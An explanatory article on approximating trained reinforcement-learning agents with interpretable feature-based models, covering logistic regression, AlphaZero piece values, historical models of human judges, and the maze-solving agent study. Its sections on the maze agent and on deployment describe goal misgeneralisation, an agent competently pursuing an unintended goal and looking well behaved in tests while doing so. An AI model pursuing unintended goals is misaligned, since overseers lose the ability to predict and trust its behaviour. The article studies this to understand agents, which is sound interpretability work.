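# Approximating trained reinforcement learning agents with interpretable feature-based models

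## What is a feature-based approximation of a trained agent, and why fit one?

A feature-based approximation of a trained agent is a simple statistical model that predicts what the agent will do from a few measurable properties of its situation. The agent is usually a neural network with a very large number of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why it acts as it does. The approximation may have only three or four numbers, one for each chosen property plus a constant, so a person can easily read them all. It can predict the agent well, but it is harder to determine how much it reveals about the way the agent decides. Psychologists who fitted the same kind of model to human experts were already arguing about this in the 1960s.

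### Agents, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it. In an invented game, the agent is a program that moves a piece around a small grid with walls, a coin and an exit, and it has 30 moves to get out. At each step it observes the state of the game, which consists of the positions of the piece, coin, exit and walls and the number of moves left. It then takes one action, moving up, down, left or right. The reward is 1 point for taking the coin and 5 points for reaching the exit within the move limit. One play from start to finish is an episode, and the total reward collected in it is the return. The return is 6 if the agent takes the coin and gets out, 5 if it goes straight to the exit, and 1 if it takes the coin but runs out of moves.

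The policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its actions. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. In one state, the coin-game agent might give "up" a probability of 0.70, "right" 0.20, "left" 0.06 and "down" 0.04. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) distinguishes such stochastic policies from deterministic ones, which map each state to a single action. Training adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected return. Formal treatments often add a discount so that later rewards count for less. For example, *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) multiplies a reward that arrives t steps in the future by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1.

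This procedure doesn't record which properties of the situation the network came to depend on. The designer of the coin game may hope that the agent weighs the distance to the coin against the time left, but if most of the training coins were near the top edge, drifting upwards would have earned nearly the same return.

### What a surrogate is, and what it is not

A surrogate is a simple model that an analyst fits to reproduce the outputs of a trained system. Vidal and Ferry (2026) give the general method in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*. Given a trained system h, called the "teacher", the analyst chooses from a family of readable models the model g that minimizes L(g, h) + λR(g), where L measures how badly g matches the teacher, R measures how complicated g is, and λ sets how much mismatch the analyst will accept for a simpler model. Because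 the teacher's outputs serve as the right answers, a good surrogate of a bad agent reproduces its mistakes.

Qian and colleagues fitted feature-based approximations to agents that play Atari video games. They ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded every state it visited and the action it took there, and fitted decision trees, linear regressions and logistic regressions to these pairs. Their features come from a neural encoder that compresses the screen into 16 numbers, so it is hard to tell what a coefficient on any one of them means. Features that a person picks and can name, such as the number of steps to the coin, avoid this problem, but the analyst may leave out the property that mattered.

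Instead of fitting a surrogate, one can train an agent that people can read in the first place. Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) describe these as the field's two prevailing approaches in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*. Their simplest example of a readable agent is a table of the learned value of every action in every state, which lets a user see why the agent chooses one action over another. In his survey, Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one. Of the surrogates, 17 are decision trees and only 2 are equations. A readable agent has the clear advantage of being its own explanation, whereas a surrogate is a separate model that can disagree with the agent. Vidal and Ferry relay a warning from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that approximate surrogates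 add another layer of opacity and possible error. Her preference for readable models is sound advice for someone about to train an agent, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand an existing network.

A surrogate also differs from an account of the network's internals because it needs only situations and the actions that followed. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did both kinds of work on one maze-solving agent in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They fitted a logistic regression to the agent's choices. Separately, they found places inside the network that track the location of the agent's target, which no regression on behaviour could have identified, and changed the agent's route by editing them.

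Some surrogates cover only a single decision. LIME, for example, samples inputs close to one case, gives the closest the most weight, and fits a linear function to the network's outputs for those inputs. Deproost and colleagues call this a local explanation, while a global explanation summarises the whole policy. A regression fitted across thousands of different situations is an attempt at a global explanation.

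### Logistic regression from scratch

Suppose the analyst of the coin game wants to predict a two-way outcome: does the agent fetch the coin in this episode, or not? She picks two features, d, the number of steps from the agent to the coin, and t, the number of moves left on the clock. The obvious model is a weighted sum,

z = b₀ + b₁d + b₂t.

A weighted sum can take any value, though, and a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Logistic regression therefore treats z as the log-odds. If p is the probability that the agent fetches the coin, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, positive values favour the coin and negative values count against it. Solving for p gives

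p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. These coefficients minimise the sum over all episodes of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the agent fetched the coin and 0 if it did not.

In an invented example, the fit returns b₀ = 1.0, b₁ = −0.5 and b₂ = 0.1. With the coin 6 steps away and 15 moves left, z = 1.0 − 3.0 + 1.5 = −0.5 and p is about 0.38, so the model predicts that the agent will leave the coin. If the coin is 4 steps away and nothing else changes, z rises to 0.5 and p to about 0.62, so the prediction flips.

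A coefficient is the change in log-odds when its feature increases by one unit and the other features stay fixed. Each extra step to the coin lowers the log-odds by 0.5, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. The effect on the probability depends on the starting point. With 25 moves left, bringing the coin from 3 steps away to 1 raises p only from 0.88 to 0.95, although the log-odds rise by the same 1.0 as before. The size of a coefficient also depends on the feature's units. If the analyst counts distance in pairs of steps, b₁ becomes −1.0 and every prediction stays the same. For agents with more than two options, the usual extension computes one weighted sum per action and converts the sums into probabilities that add up to 1.

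These models are often fitted with L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. A coefficient is nonzero only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds. Weak features tend to get a coefficient of exactly zero, which leaves a shorter list of features to read.

In a train/validation split, the analyst fits the coefficients on one part of the recorded situations and measures accuracy on the rest. A model that has learned only chance patterns in its training cases will do well on the first part and worse on the second.

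### What analysts want from it

The simplest reason to fit a model is to predict how the agent will behave in untested situations. Mini and colleagues assume that safe deployment requires such predictions, and they point out that a system can look well behaved in tests while competently pursuing an unintended goal elsewhere. A fitted model gives a prediction for any new situation whose features the analyst can measure, but this prediction is an extrapolation and becomes less trustworthy the further the situation is from those in the data.

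Analysts also look for unintended influences on the agent. In the coin game, one could add a feature for whether the coin is in the upper half of the grid. If its coefficient is clearly nonzero even with distance and time in the model, the agent may have learned something its designer did not intend. This result would be worth investigating, but it proves little by itself, because the coin's height could be correlated with some other property that the analyst left out.

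Researchers also fit these models to find hypotheses about the agent's mechanism. Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics on the maze-solving agent, describes how the group first watched videos of it, formed hunches about what drew it one way or the other, and tried to predict its choice at the forks. A regression makes such hunches precise enough to test, and researchers can use the ones that hold up to decide what to look for inside the network.

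Engineers sometimes want a surrogate that can replace the agent instead. Deproost and colleagues mention small microcontrollers that cannot run a deep network, and users who will not deploy a controller without guarantees of its stability. These engineers care most about the return the surrogate achieves, while someone studying the agent cares about fidelity, which is how often the surrogate and the agent choose the same action.

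### Models of human judges

The idea is older than practical neural networks. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) traces it to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, who proposed using linear models to find out what was on a corn judge's mind. After the Second World War, psychologists took up the idea in earnest to study clinicians.

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, modeled a judgment as a weighted sum of the items in a patient's file and fitted the weights to the judge's own past answers. In one task, judges rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine items each. The best weighted sum correlated 0.948 with Judge 15's ratings and 0.829 with Judge 18's. When the judges rated the same files again some days later, Judge 15's two sets of ratings correlated 0.876 and Judge 18's correlated 0.836, so the weighted sum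 matched Judge 15's ratings more closely than his own repeat ratings did.

Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the items according to how much each had counted. Judge 18's division agreed well with the weights derived from the regression. Judge 15's agreed less well, although the formula predicted his judgments almost perfectly. Another psychologist described an elaborate method of rating sociability, in which some test scores counted only in pairs and only at the extremes. Hoffman built a model to match that description, and it correlated 0.88 with the man's ratings, while a plain weighted sum reached 0.91. The psychologist may have used a simpler method than he believed, but the result fits equally well with a complicated process that a sum happens to imitate.

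Hoffman illustrated this problem with algebra. If X + Y predicts a judge's answers, then so does the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY, which is the same number when the sum is positive. No one could tell from the answers which calculation the judge performed, or whether he performed either. Hoffman wrote that even perfect prediction would not justify concluding that the mental process had been "discovered". He called a model that predicts the answers without establishing how the judge reached them "paramorphic". The term comes from mineralogy, where calcite is a paramorph of aragonite because it has the same chemical formula but a different crystal structure.

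Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed how good the predictions could be all the same. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged 861 patients as more or less psychotic from the 11 scores of a personality test. Goldberg fitted a regression to each psychologist's judgments on half of the patients and compared man and model on the other half. In 86% of the comparisons the model came closer to the true diagnosis than the person it imitated, mainly, he argued, because it applied the same weights every time and people have off days. He was cautious about anything beyond prediction: researchers had used such models to explain how clinicians combine information, "probably somewhat inappropriately". (Some psychologists of the period called a judge's fitted weights his "policy". In reinforcement learning the policy is the agent's actual rule, and the fitted weights belong to the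 surrogate.)

Dawes explains that a weighted sum can do well even if nobody computes one, because linear models work whenever each item of information pushes the outcome in a constant direction, whatever the other items are. Many processes meet that condition at least roughly, so a good linear fit is weak evidence about which of them is at work. A good fit doesn't determine the weights either. When Dawes predicted how professors would rate 111 graduate students, regression weights gave a correlation of 0.38 on new cases, while weighting three standardised measures equally gave 0.48. He also insisted that people have to choose the variables and that the model only combines them, which applies to the study of agents too. Better alternatives can also turn up decades later. *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, a reanalysis of the data Goldberg had used, found that models that account for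 the scatter among a patient's scores fit the clinicians' judgments better than the linear one.

Computer scientists applied the same approach to neural networks in the 1990s. Vidal and Ferry cite TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik published in 1995, among the early methods for extracting rules or decision trees from a trained network. Work on reinforcement learning agents came later. A network is in some ways easier to study than a clinician. With its weights frozen, it normally gives the same probabilities for the same input, so a surrogate cannot improve on it by averaging out inconsistencies. An analyst can also test it in thousands of situations, changing one detail at a time. Being able to make these changes is the most important advantage, because Hoffman's objection applies to any model fitted to a record of past choices, and deliberate changes produce evidence that such a record may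 not contain.

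## How is such a model built, step by step?

The analyst must decide what to predict, which situations to use, which features to compute and in what units, what form of model to fit, how to measure its errors, and which data to hold out for testing. Each decision changes what the coefficients mean, so two analysts can fit sound models to the same agent and get coefficients that measure different things.

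AlphaZero makes a good worked example because chess players already have numbers to compare with the coefficients. It is a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for every move, which is the policy, together with a value v between −1 and 1. The value estimates the result for the player about to move, where 1 is a win, 0 a draw and −1 a loss. A search procedure then explores many continuations, running the network on each, before the program picks a move. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, switched the search off and studied the network alone. In their simplest model they predicted v from five features, one each for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens: the number the player to move has, minus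 the number the opponent has. The model is

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b),

where c is the list of five differences, w the list of five weights, w·c the weighted sum, and b a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and it is also the last operation in the network's own value output.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 0, a pawn has a weight of 0.2, a knight 0.61 and a queen 1.9. The model predicts a value of 0.20 for a player who is one pawn ahead, 0.54 for a player who is a knight ahead, and 0.96 for a player who is a queen ahead. A further pawn on top of the queen adds only 0.01, because the value cannot pass 1. A weight is therefore a fixed change in the sum inside the tanh, while the resulting change in value depends on the starting point. This is the behaviour of logistic regression, and the two models are in fact the same. If (v + 1)/2 is the player's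 expected score, with a draw counting as half a win, then

(1 + tanh x)/2 = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)),

so the model is a logistic regression for the expected score with every coefficient doubled. The invented pawn weight of 0.2 adds 0.4 to the log-odds.

### What to predict

In the coin game from the previous section, an analyst could predict a single action, such as whether the agent moves up in the current state. A coefficient on the distance to the coin would then describe one step of play. She could instead use features of the starting position to predict an episode's outcome, such as whether the agent gets the coin. Those coefficients would reflect everything that happens in between, including chance and later mistakes, and each episode would supply only one data point. The maze study in the next section predicts an outcome of this kind, and its features include distances in the maze.

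With access to the network she can predict its action probabilities directly. A log of actions loses information that the probabilities keep, because a recorded "up" looks the same whether the agent gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, fitted a surrogate to action probabilities using softmax regression, the extension of logistic regression to several actions. If z(a) is the weighted sum for action a, the probability of that action is

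p(a) = e^(z(a)) / Σ e^(z(a′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions. The logarithm of p(up)/p(left) is then z(up) − z(left), so adding the same amount to a feature's coefficient for every action changes no prediction. This makes single coefficients easy to misread. A positive coefficient for "up" doesn't show that the feature makes "up" more likely. The feature does so only where its coefficient for "up" is larger than the average of its coefficients over all the actions, weighted by their current probabilities.

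A model of the value output, such as the one for AlphaZero, describes how favourable the network's estimate of a position is, but it doesn't directly describe how the network chooses moves. For example, a large weight on having an extra queen wouldn't show whether the policy captures a queen whenever it can. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of the chess network Leela, uses the policy instead. It relates chess concepts such as material to the choice of moves by measuring, for each layer of the network, how much those concepts would be expected to change if moves followed the distribution associated with that layer.

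### Which situations to sample

McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 games at random from a large archive of human chess, removed duplicate positions, and sampled 100,000 positions for fitting and 30,000 for testing. They used the same sample for every version of the network, so a change in a fitted weight during training reflects a change in the network. A sample of AlphaZero's own games would have shifted as its play improved. However, the weights describe how the network evaluates positions from human games, which may differ from those it reaches itself.

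To estimate the piece values, they used only positions in which at least one piece count differed between the two sides. When all five differences are zero, the model predicts tanh(b) whatever the weights are, so positions with equal material only help to fit the constant b. The unequal positions include many from the middle of an exchange, when one player has just captured a piece and the other is about to take one back. Piece counts are a poor guide to who is winning in such positions, and the network's evaluation may well reflect the coming recapture.

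The sample also affects how accurate a model can be. Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026), in *PAWN*, trained networks to predict what a single piece is worth in a given position, measured in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. One dataset came from Magnus Carlsen's games, including fast online ones, and the other from grandmasters' slow tournament games of 2023. The best model's average error was 73 centipawns on the first and 65 on the second. Tang and colleagues suspect that slow games between strong players follow more regular patterns.

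Dispoto and colleagues collected situations only once, from the agent's own play. A surrogate fitted this way can drift into states the agent never visited, which is a problem if the surrogate will run in the agent's place.

### Which features, and in what units

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that turns a position into a number. A simple one is 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. For a second model, they took six more complex concepts from Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess program with a handwritten evaluation function: material, imbalance (a score for how well each side's mix of pieces works together), mobility, king safety, threats and space. Each of these reflects the programmers' judgment as well as facts about the board. The threats score, for example, depends on which threats are present and how serious the programmers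 considered each one. A small weight on this score could mean that the network doesn't use threats, or that it weighs them differently.

Reusing an engine's concepts is convenient, and the Leela study also took its concepts from Stockfish 8. But *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that this kind of analysis interprets the machine in terms of human knowledge, which limits what it can find. As with the coin's height in the coin game, a chosen feature may also get credit for the effect of a property that nobody thought to measure.

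A feature should also be measured from the same player's perspective as the value it helps predict. AlphaZero's value refers to the player about to move. If a feature counted White's pieces minus Black's in every position, an extra white rook would go with a high value on White's turn and a low value on Black's, and the two effects would largely cancel in the fitted weight. The piece-count features avoid this by subtracting the opponent's pieces from those of the player to move. Similarly, the Leela study reverses the sign of its aggregate scores when Black is to move.

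McGrath and colleagues left piece counts as they were because they have a natural unit. The Stockfish concepts have no such unit, and a point of mobility is not comparable to a point of king safety, so they divided each concept by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies across the sample. Each weight then gives the effect of a typical-sized difference in its concept, so the weights can be roughly compared. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes each weight depend on the sample. If an analyst added more lopsided positions, the standard deviation of material would rise, and its standardised weight could rise too, even though the network had not changed.

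To get piece values, researchers usually divide every weight by the weight of a pawn. This removes the overall scale and makes each value a ratio, so a knight's value can fall either because knights matter less or because pawns matter more.

### Which model, and how to count its errors

To fit the weights, the analyst needs a loss, which measures how bad each error is. McGrath and colleagues minimised the average absolute error, |v̂ − v|, often called the L1 loss. (This is separate from L1 regularisation, which their value model does not use.) They first tried squared error but found that it systematically underestimated the piece weights.

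They don't explain why, but half-finished exchanges are a plausible cause. Suppose the player to move is a knight ahead in five invented positions. The network values four of them at 0.6 and the fifth at −0.4, because the opponent is about to win material back. If a model has one weight and no constant, minimizing squared error makes it predict the mean of the five values, 0.4, and minimizing absolute error makes it predict the median, 0.6. The corresponding knight weights are 0.42 and 0.69. The one unusual position reduces the weight by more than a third under squared error and doesn't change it under absolute error.

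The first number summarises all positions with an extra knight and the second summarises the ordinary ones, so neither is simply the correct one. The word "underestimated" also implies a standard, probably the values that chess players already use. If so, the choice of loss explains some of the later agreement between AlphaZero's weights and those values.

Tang and colleagues made a similar change five years later. They replaced squared error with Huber loss, which squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, and changed how they scaled the target. The average error of their simplest networks fell from about 132 centipawns to about 78. They also changed other parts of the training and did not test each change separately, so Huber loss may account for only part of the improvement.

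A loss can also make some situations count for more than others. Dispoto and colleagues want the surrogate to match the agent where a wrong action is costly. They use the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the expected return from state s under the agent's policy and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows its policy. Their procedure raises the surrogate's probability of taking high-advantage actions, and it also penalises the squared differences between the surrogate's probabilities and the agent's. They tested it on a pole-balancing task with 100 possible actions, many of which had the same effect. The combined objective earned a higher and less variable return than imitation alone. In a second task, driving a car out of a valley, imitation alone was sufficient.

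This objective is sensible for building a usable replacement for the agent, but it has a drawback for understanding the agent, because the coefficients now describe its behaviour mainly in high-stakes states. Where the two parts of the objective conflict, the coefficients also shift away from what the agent does and towards what would earn a high return.

### What to hold out

A model with five weights and a constant cannot memorise 100,000 positions, so a test set matters less for AlphaZero's piece values than for larger models. The data still needs to be divided carefully. Tang and colleagues first assigned individual entries at random, which put positions from the same game in both the training and validation sets. They then switched to assigning whole games. Even so, 6 to 8% of the validation positions also appeared in the training data, because different games share the same openings.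 Their small networks had nearly identical errors on the two sets. Their best large network had an average error of 53 centipawns on the training games and 65 on the validation games.

A test set of new positions can show whether the weights hold for the same network in other situations, but not whether another network trained in the same way would have similar weights. For the peer-reviewed version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) fitted the models to three separately trained networks and reported 95% confidence intervals for the average weights. This guards against mistaking an accident of one training run for a property of AlphaZero. However, the main text doesn't report how accurately the fitted models predicted the value output on the test positions, so it doesn't show how much of the network's evaluation the features account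 for.

### How the weights changed during training

DeepMind saved copies of the network throughout a million training steps, and McGrath and colleagues fitted the same model to each copy. After about 128,000 steps, the piece weights approached the values in chess books, which commonly count a knight or bishop as 3 pawns, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. AlphaZero had learned roughly the same values as human players without using human games.

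The model with six standardised Stockfish concepts gives a rough order of learning. In the 2021 preprint, material begins to matter at about 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 and beyond. Space comes late and has a low weight, and imbalance gets a small negative one. The 2022 article, with its three networks, changes some of this. Material and space are the first concepts whose weights differ significantly from zero, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility follow after 8,000 steps and increase substantially only from 32,000. The weight on imbalance is nonzero at 32,000 steps but soon returns to about zero, so the negative sign in the preprint does not deserve much interpretation. (A later section explains how a feature can get a negative weight even when more of it is good for the player.)

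The two accounts of space conflict less than they seem to, because a weight can differ significantly from zero and still be too small to matter. Significance depends on how precisely the analyst can estimate the weight. The order of learning therefore depends partly on whether the analyst records when each weight first becomes detectable or when it becomes large.

A concept's weight can also grow during training when its relative importance has not changed. If a network's value outputs all move further from zero as it becomes more confident, every weight in the model will grow. Dividing by the pawn weight removes this effect from the piece values, but the six concept weights are not corrected this way. Comparing them with each other at one checkpoint is therefore safer than reading each weight's curve by itself.

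Some evidence from outside the regression also supports this order. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, looked at games between checkpoints before he saw the other results. He judged that the network had a crude understanding of material at 16,000 steps and a solid grasp of it at 32,000. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. His impression of a hundred games is less rigorous evidence than a fitted weight, but it concerns how the program played, which the value regression does not measure.

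### Fitting game results instead of the network

DeepMind had published piece values for AlphaZero a year before the preprint, in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020). That paper used the same five piece-count differences and the same tanh, but predicted the final result of the game, again as 1, 0 or −1. The data came from 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. When each weight is divided by the pawn weight, a knight is worth 3.05 pawns, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5. The rook value is slightly above the range of 4.5 to 5.5 that the paper cites from existing systems, and the other values fall within or close to the usual ranges.

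These numbers describe how material relates to winning when AlphaZero plays itself, so they include the effects of the search, the opponent's replies and everything else that happened before the game ended. Weights fitted to the value output describe the network's immediate evaluation of a position. The difference is clearest with an untrained network. Its value output has no reliable connection with material, and the 2022 article found no significant concept weights at that stage. But if two untrained networks played each other, the one with more pieces would probably still win more often, because extra pieces create more chances of an accidental checkmate. A regression on the results would then give positive piece weights for a network that does not take material into account.

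For a well-trained network the two approaches should give similar answers, because training adjusts the value output to predict game results. Game results are noisier, though. All positions in a game share the same result, so the positions from the 10,000 games provide far less independent evidence than the same number of positions from separate games would.

The two targets also need different loss functions. Suppose that players who are a pawn ahead win 40% of their games, draw 50% and lose 10%. If a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the mean result is 0.3, which reflects the advantage. The median is 0, so a model that minimised absolute error would tend to treat the pawn as worthless. Squared error is therefore the better choice for predicting game results, although it is the worse choice for predicting AlphaZero's value output, according to McGrath and colleagues.

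Tomašev and colleagues also trained AlphaZero on chess with altered rules. When pawns could move sideways, a knight was worth only 1.8 pawns and a queen 5.92. Knights and queens moved as before, so much of the drop from standard chess comes from measuring them against stronger pawns.

Tang and colleagues describe a 2025 analysis by Pav that estimated piece values by fitting a logistic regression to the results of a large sample of online games. This is close to the 2020 method, except that the games did not come from AlphaZero. Tang and colleagues themselves used the program Stockfish 17 to evaluate a position before and after removing one piece, and took the difference as the value of that piece. Their method involves no regression on piece counts. The values in the table come from the median for each type of piece.

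| Source | What the values measure | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common teaching values | Convention | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Results of AlphaZero's games against itself | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Tang and colleagues | Change in Stockfish 17's evaluation when the piece is removed | 3.29 | 3.54 | 3.77 | 5.14 |

Tang and colleagues suspect that the figures for rooks and queens are low because Stockfish 17's evaluation is calibrated to the chances of winning, drawing and losing, so losing more material makes little difference once a player is clearly behind. The low figures do not mean that the program plays as if a queen were worth five pawns. The invented weights from the start of this section produce the same pattern. In a level position, losing a pawn lowers the predicted value by 0.20 and losing a queen lowers it by 0.96. The drop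 for the queen is 4.8 times as large, although the queen's weight is 9.5 times the pawn's.

### How this differs from probing

Much of the AlphaZero study consists of probing, which also uses regression but runs in the opposite direction. In the value regression, human concepts are the features and the network's output is the target. A probe takes the network's activations, the numbers that its units produce for a given position, as features and tries to predict a human concept:

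ĉ = w·z + b,

where z is the list of activations at one layer. AlphaZero's network has 20 layers of this kind with 16,384 activations each, so McGrath and colleagues used L1 regularisation to keep most of the weights at zero. They fitted a separate probe for each concept, layer and checkpoint.

The main result of a probe is its accuracy, and researchers rarely read the individual weights. High accuracy shows that a simple formula can recover the concept from that layer. For instance, once the network had trained for 64,000 steps, probes on the tenth layer and later explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish 8's total score. The board position already determines every concept, so the network cannot add information about one, but it can put that information into a form that a linear formula can use. Comparing the layers shows where this happens.

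A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the concept. For example, probes could recover imbalance from the early layers but not from the last layer before the value output, and its weight in the value regression was close to zero. Together, these results support the view that imbalance plays little direct part in the final evaluation better than either would alone. Conversely, a concept can get a large weight in the value regression because it correlates with something else the network computes, even if no layer represents the concept itself. McGrath and colleagues note that their methods find correlations and do not establish causes.

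### Linear models, additive models and trees

A weighted sum assumes that each extra unit of a feature has the same effect, whatever its current level and whatever the other features are. An additive model drops the first assumption. For the coin game, with the coin d steps away and t moves left, it replaces the products b₁d and b₂t with curves:

z = b₀ + f₁(d) + f₂(t).

If the agent treats all nearby coins alike, the curve f₁ could be flat up to five steps and then fall steeply. For each feature, the reader has to look at a graph instead of a single number, but can still consider the features one at a time.

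An additive model cannot express an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. If the distance to the coin affects the agent's behavior only when the agent has plenty of time, no choice of f₁ and f₂ will capture that. A decision tree can capture it, for example by predicting "no coin" if t is below 8 and otherwise testing whether d is below 6. Readers interpret a tree by following the conditions that lead to each prediction, since it has no coefficients. Trees are less suited to rules that trade one feature against another. If the agent fetches the coin whenever t exceeds d by more than 10, a linear model can represent the rule exactly, while a tree that tests one feature at a time has to approximate it with a long series of steps.

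If an analyst suspects a particular interaction, they can keep the linear model and add the product d × t as a feature. The coefficient on d then gives the effect of distance when t is zero, which is rarely the case of interest. In chess, a piece's value depends on the stage of the game and the other pieces, so the single number that the model of AlphaZero gives for a bishop is an average over positions where bishops have quite different values.

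A simple model can also make an agent look simpler than it is. Dispoto and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to an agent that traded a financial instrument and was built from tree-based models with many inputs. The surrogate relied mainly on two features, the quantities that other traders were offering to buy and to sell at the best current prices. It bought when the buy quantity was larger and sold when the sell quantity was larger. Its profit was satisfactory compared with the agent's, and Dispoto and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned this rule. But the importance scores from the agent's own trees were high for most of the features, so the rule may be only the part of the agent's behaviour that a weighted sum can reproduce. Dispoto and colleagues name the limited expressiveness of linear models as the main limitation of their approach and suggest additive models and decision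 rules for future work.

A more flexible model doesn't help if the features lack the necessary information. Tang and colleagues gave three small neural networks only the type, colour and square of a piece, and making the networks larger changed the average error by less than 1 centipawn. Any model with these inputs has to give the same value to every black bishop on a given square. One of the small networks valued a black bishop on g7 at 539 centipawns in two different positions. A network that also received a summary of the whole board valued it at 453 in the position where pawns blocked it and 950 in the one where it supported an attack. The summary reduced the average error on the tournament games from 78 to 65 centipawns. But it consists of 512 unnamed numbers that another network learned to compute, so the extra accuracy came from features whose coefficients nobody could have interpreted.

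## What did the study of the maze-solving agent find?

The features in the maze study are distances between squares, so their coefficients are easy to interpret. Mini and colleagues used three of these distances to predict whether the agent would reach its target. They were right in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always predicting the more common outcome. The coefficients for two of the distances kept the expected sign in nearly every check. The evidence for the third, the straight-line distance to the target, is weaker, and published accounts differ on some of it.

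### The network and its mazes

Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent for an earlier study of goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in new situations. The agent is a neural network with 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights, and it steers a mouse through a maze. Reaching a piece of cheese earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. At each step the network receives a 64-by-64-pixel image of the whole maze and outputs probabilities for moving in each of the four directions and for staying put. It has no memory of earlier steps.

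The mazes come from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. They range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares and have no loops, so exactly one direct path joins any two squares. The mouse always starts at the bottom left.

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 of these networks, each on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps. In training, the cheese for network n was always in the n×n squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network with n = 5. When they tested it in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top right instead.

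In some mazes the mouse went to neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues describe one in which it stops far below the corner region, and they admit that they at first dismissed such cases as exceptions. The regressions predict whether the mouse reached the cheese, so the mazes counted as failures include some in which it didn't go to the corner either.

The analysis uses only mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top-right corner. It leaves out mazes where the cheese lies on the way to the corner, because the mouse does not have to choose between the two.

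### The March analysis

Mini and colleagues published their first results in a forum post in March 2023. The videos had suggested that three distances influence the mouse: from the decision square to the cheese, from the decision square to the corner, and from the cheese to the corner. Each distance can be a path distance, which counts legal steps, or a straight-line distance, which ignores the walls. The corner can be the single top-right square or the 5×5 region that held the cheese in training. Combining these options gives ten features. The eleventh is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the bottom-left point of the game grid. The group included it because a fixed grid position might be easier for a network to use than the top-right square, whose position changes from maze to maze.

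They fitted a logistic regression with L1 regularisation to 8,000 mazes and tested it on 2,000 others. To choose the features, Grietzer fitted a model with all eleven, then refitted it eleven times, leaving out a different feature each time. Accuracy on the test mazes dropped noticeably when he left out any one of four features. A model with only those four was as accurate as the full model. Removing any of the four made it worse, and adding any of the other seven did not improve it.

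The four-feature model was right in 83.3% of the test mazes, against a base rate of 69.1%. The largest coefficient in magnitude, −2.786, was for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner square. The path distance from the decision square to the cheese had a coefficient of −1.084, and the straight-line distance between them had a coefficient of −0.623. The negative signs mean that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when these distances are longer.

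Two mazes illustrate the largest coefficient. In the first, the mouse goes four squares out of its way to get the cheese. In the second, the cheese is closer to the mouse by both path and straight-line distance but farther from the corner, and the mouse does not go two squares out of its way to get it.

The straight-line distance to the cheese interested the group for a different reason. An agent that maximised discounted reward would take into account how many steps away the cheese was, but a straight line through walls would make no difference to it. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, had proposed testing for this effect before the work began. (A later section discusses what it might imply about the agent's goals.)

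The fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the corner region, had a coefficient of +1.326, which surprised the researchers. It meant the mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. They had expected the opposite, because the mouse had always found its cheese near the corner in training. The coefficient was negative when this distance was the only feature in the model but positive in the four-feature model, and removing the distance from that model made its predictions clearly worse. The researchers wrote that they were confused, and guessed that a plain regression was too simple for the structure of the problem.

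The selection procedure was also less informative than it looks. The mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner square always runs through the decision square, and its length is the path distance from the cheese to the decision square plus the path distance from there to the corner. Any one of these three features can be calculated from the other two, so leaving one out of the eleven-feature model removes no information. Accuracy still fell when Grietzer left out the path distance to the cheese, so the loss must have come from the L1 penalty or from chance. He also seems to have chosen the features by their accuracy on the same test mazes that gave the 83.3%, which would make that figure slightly too high.

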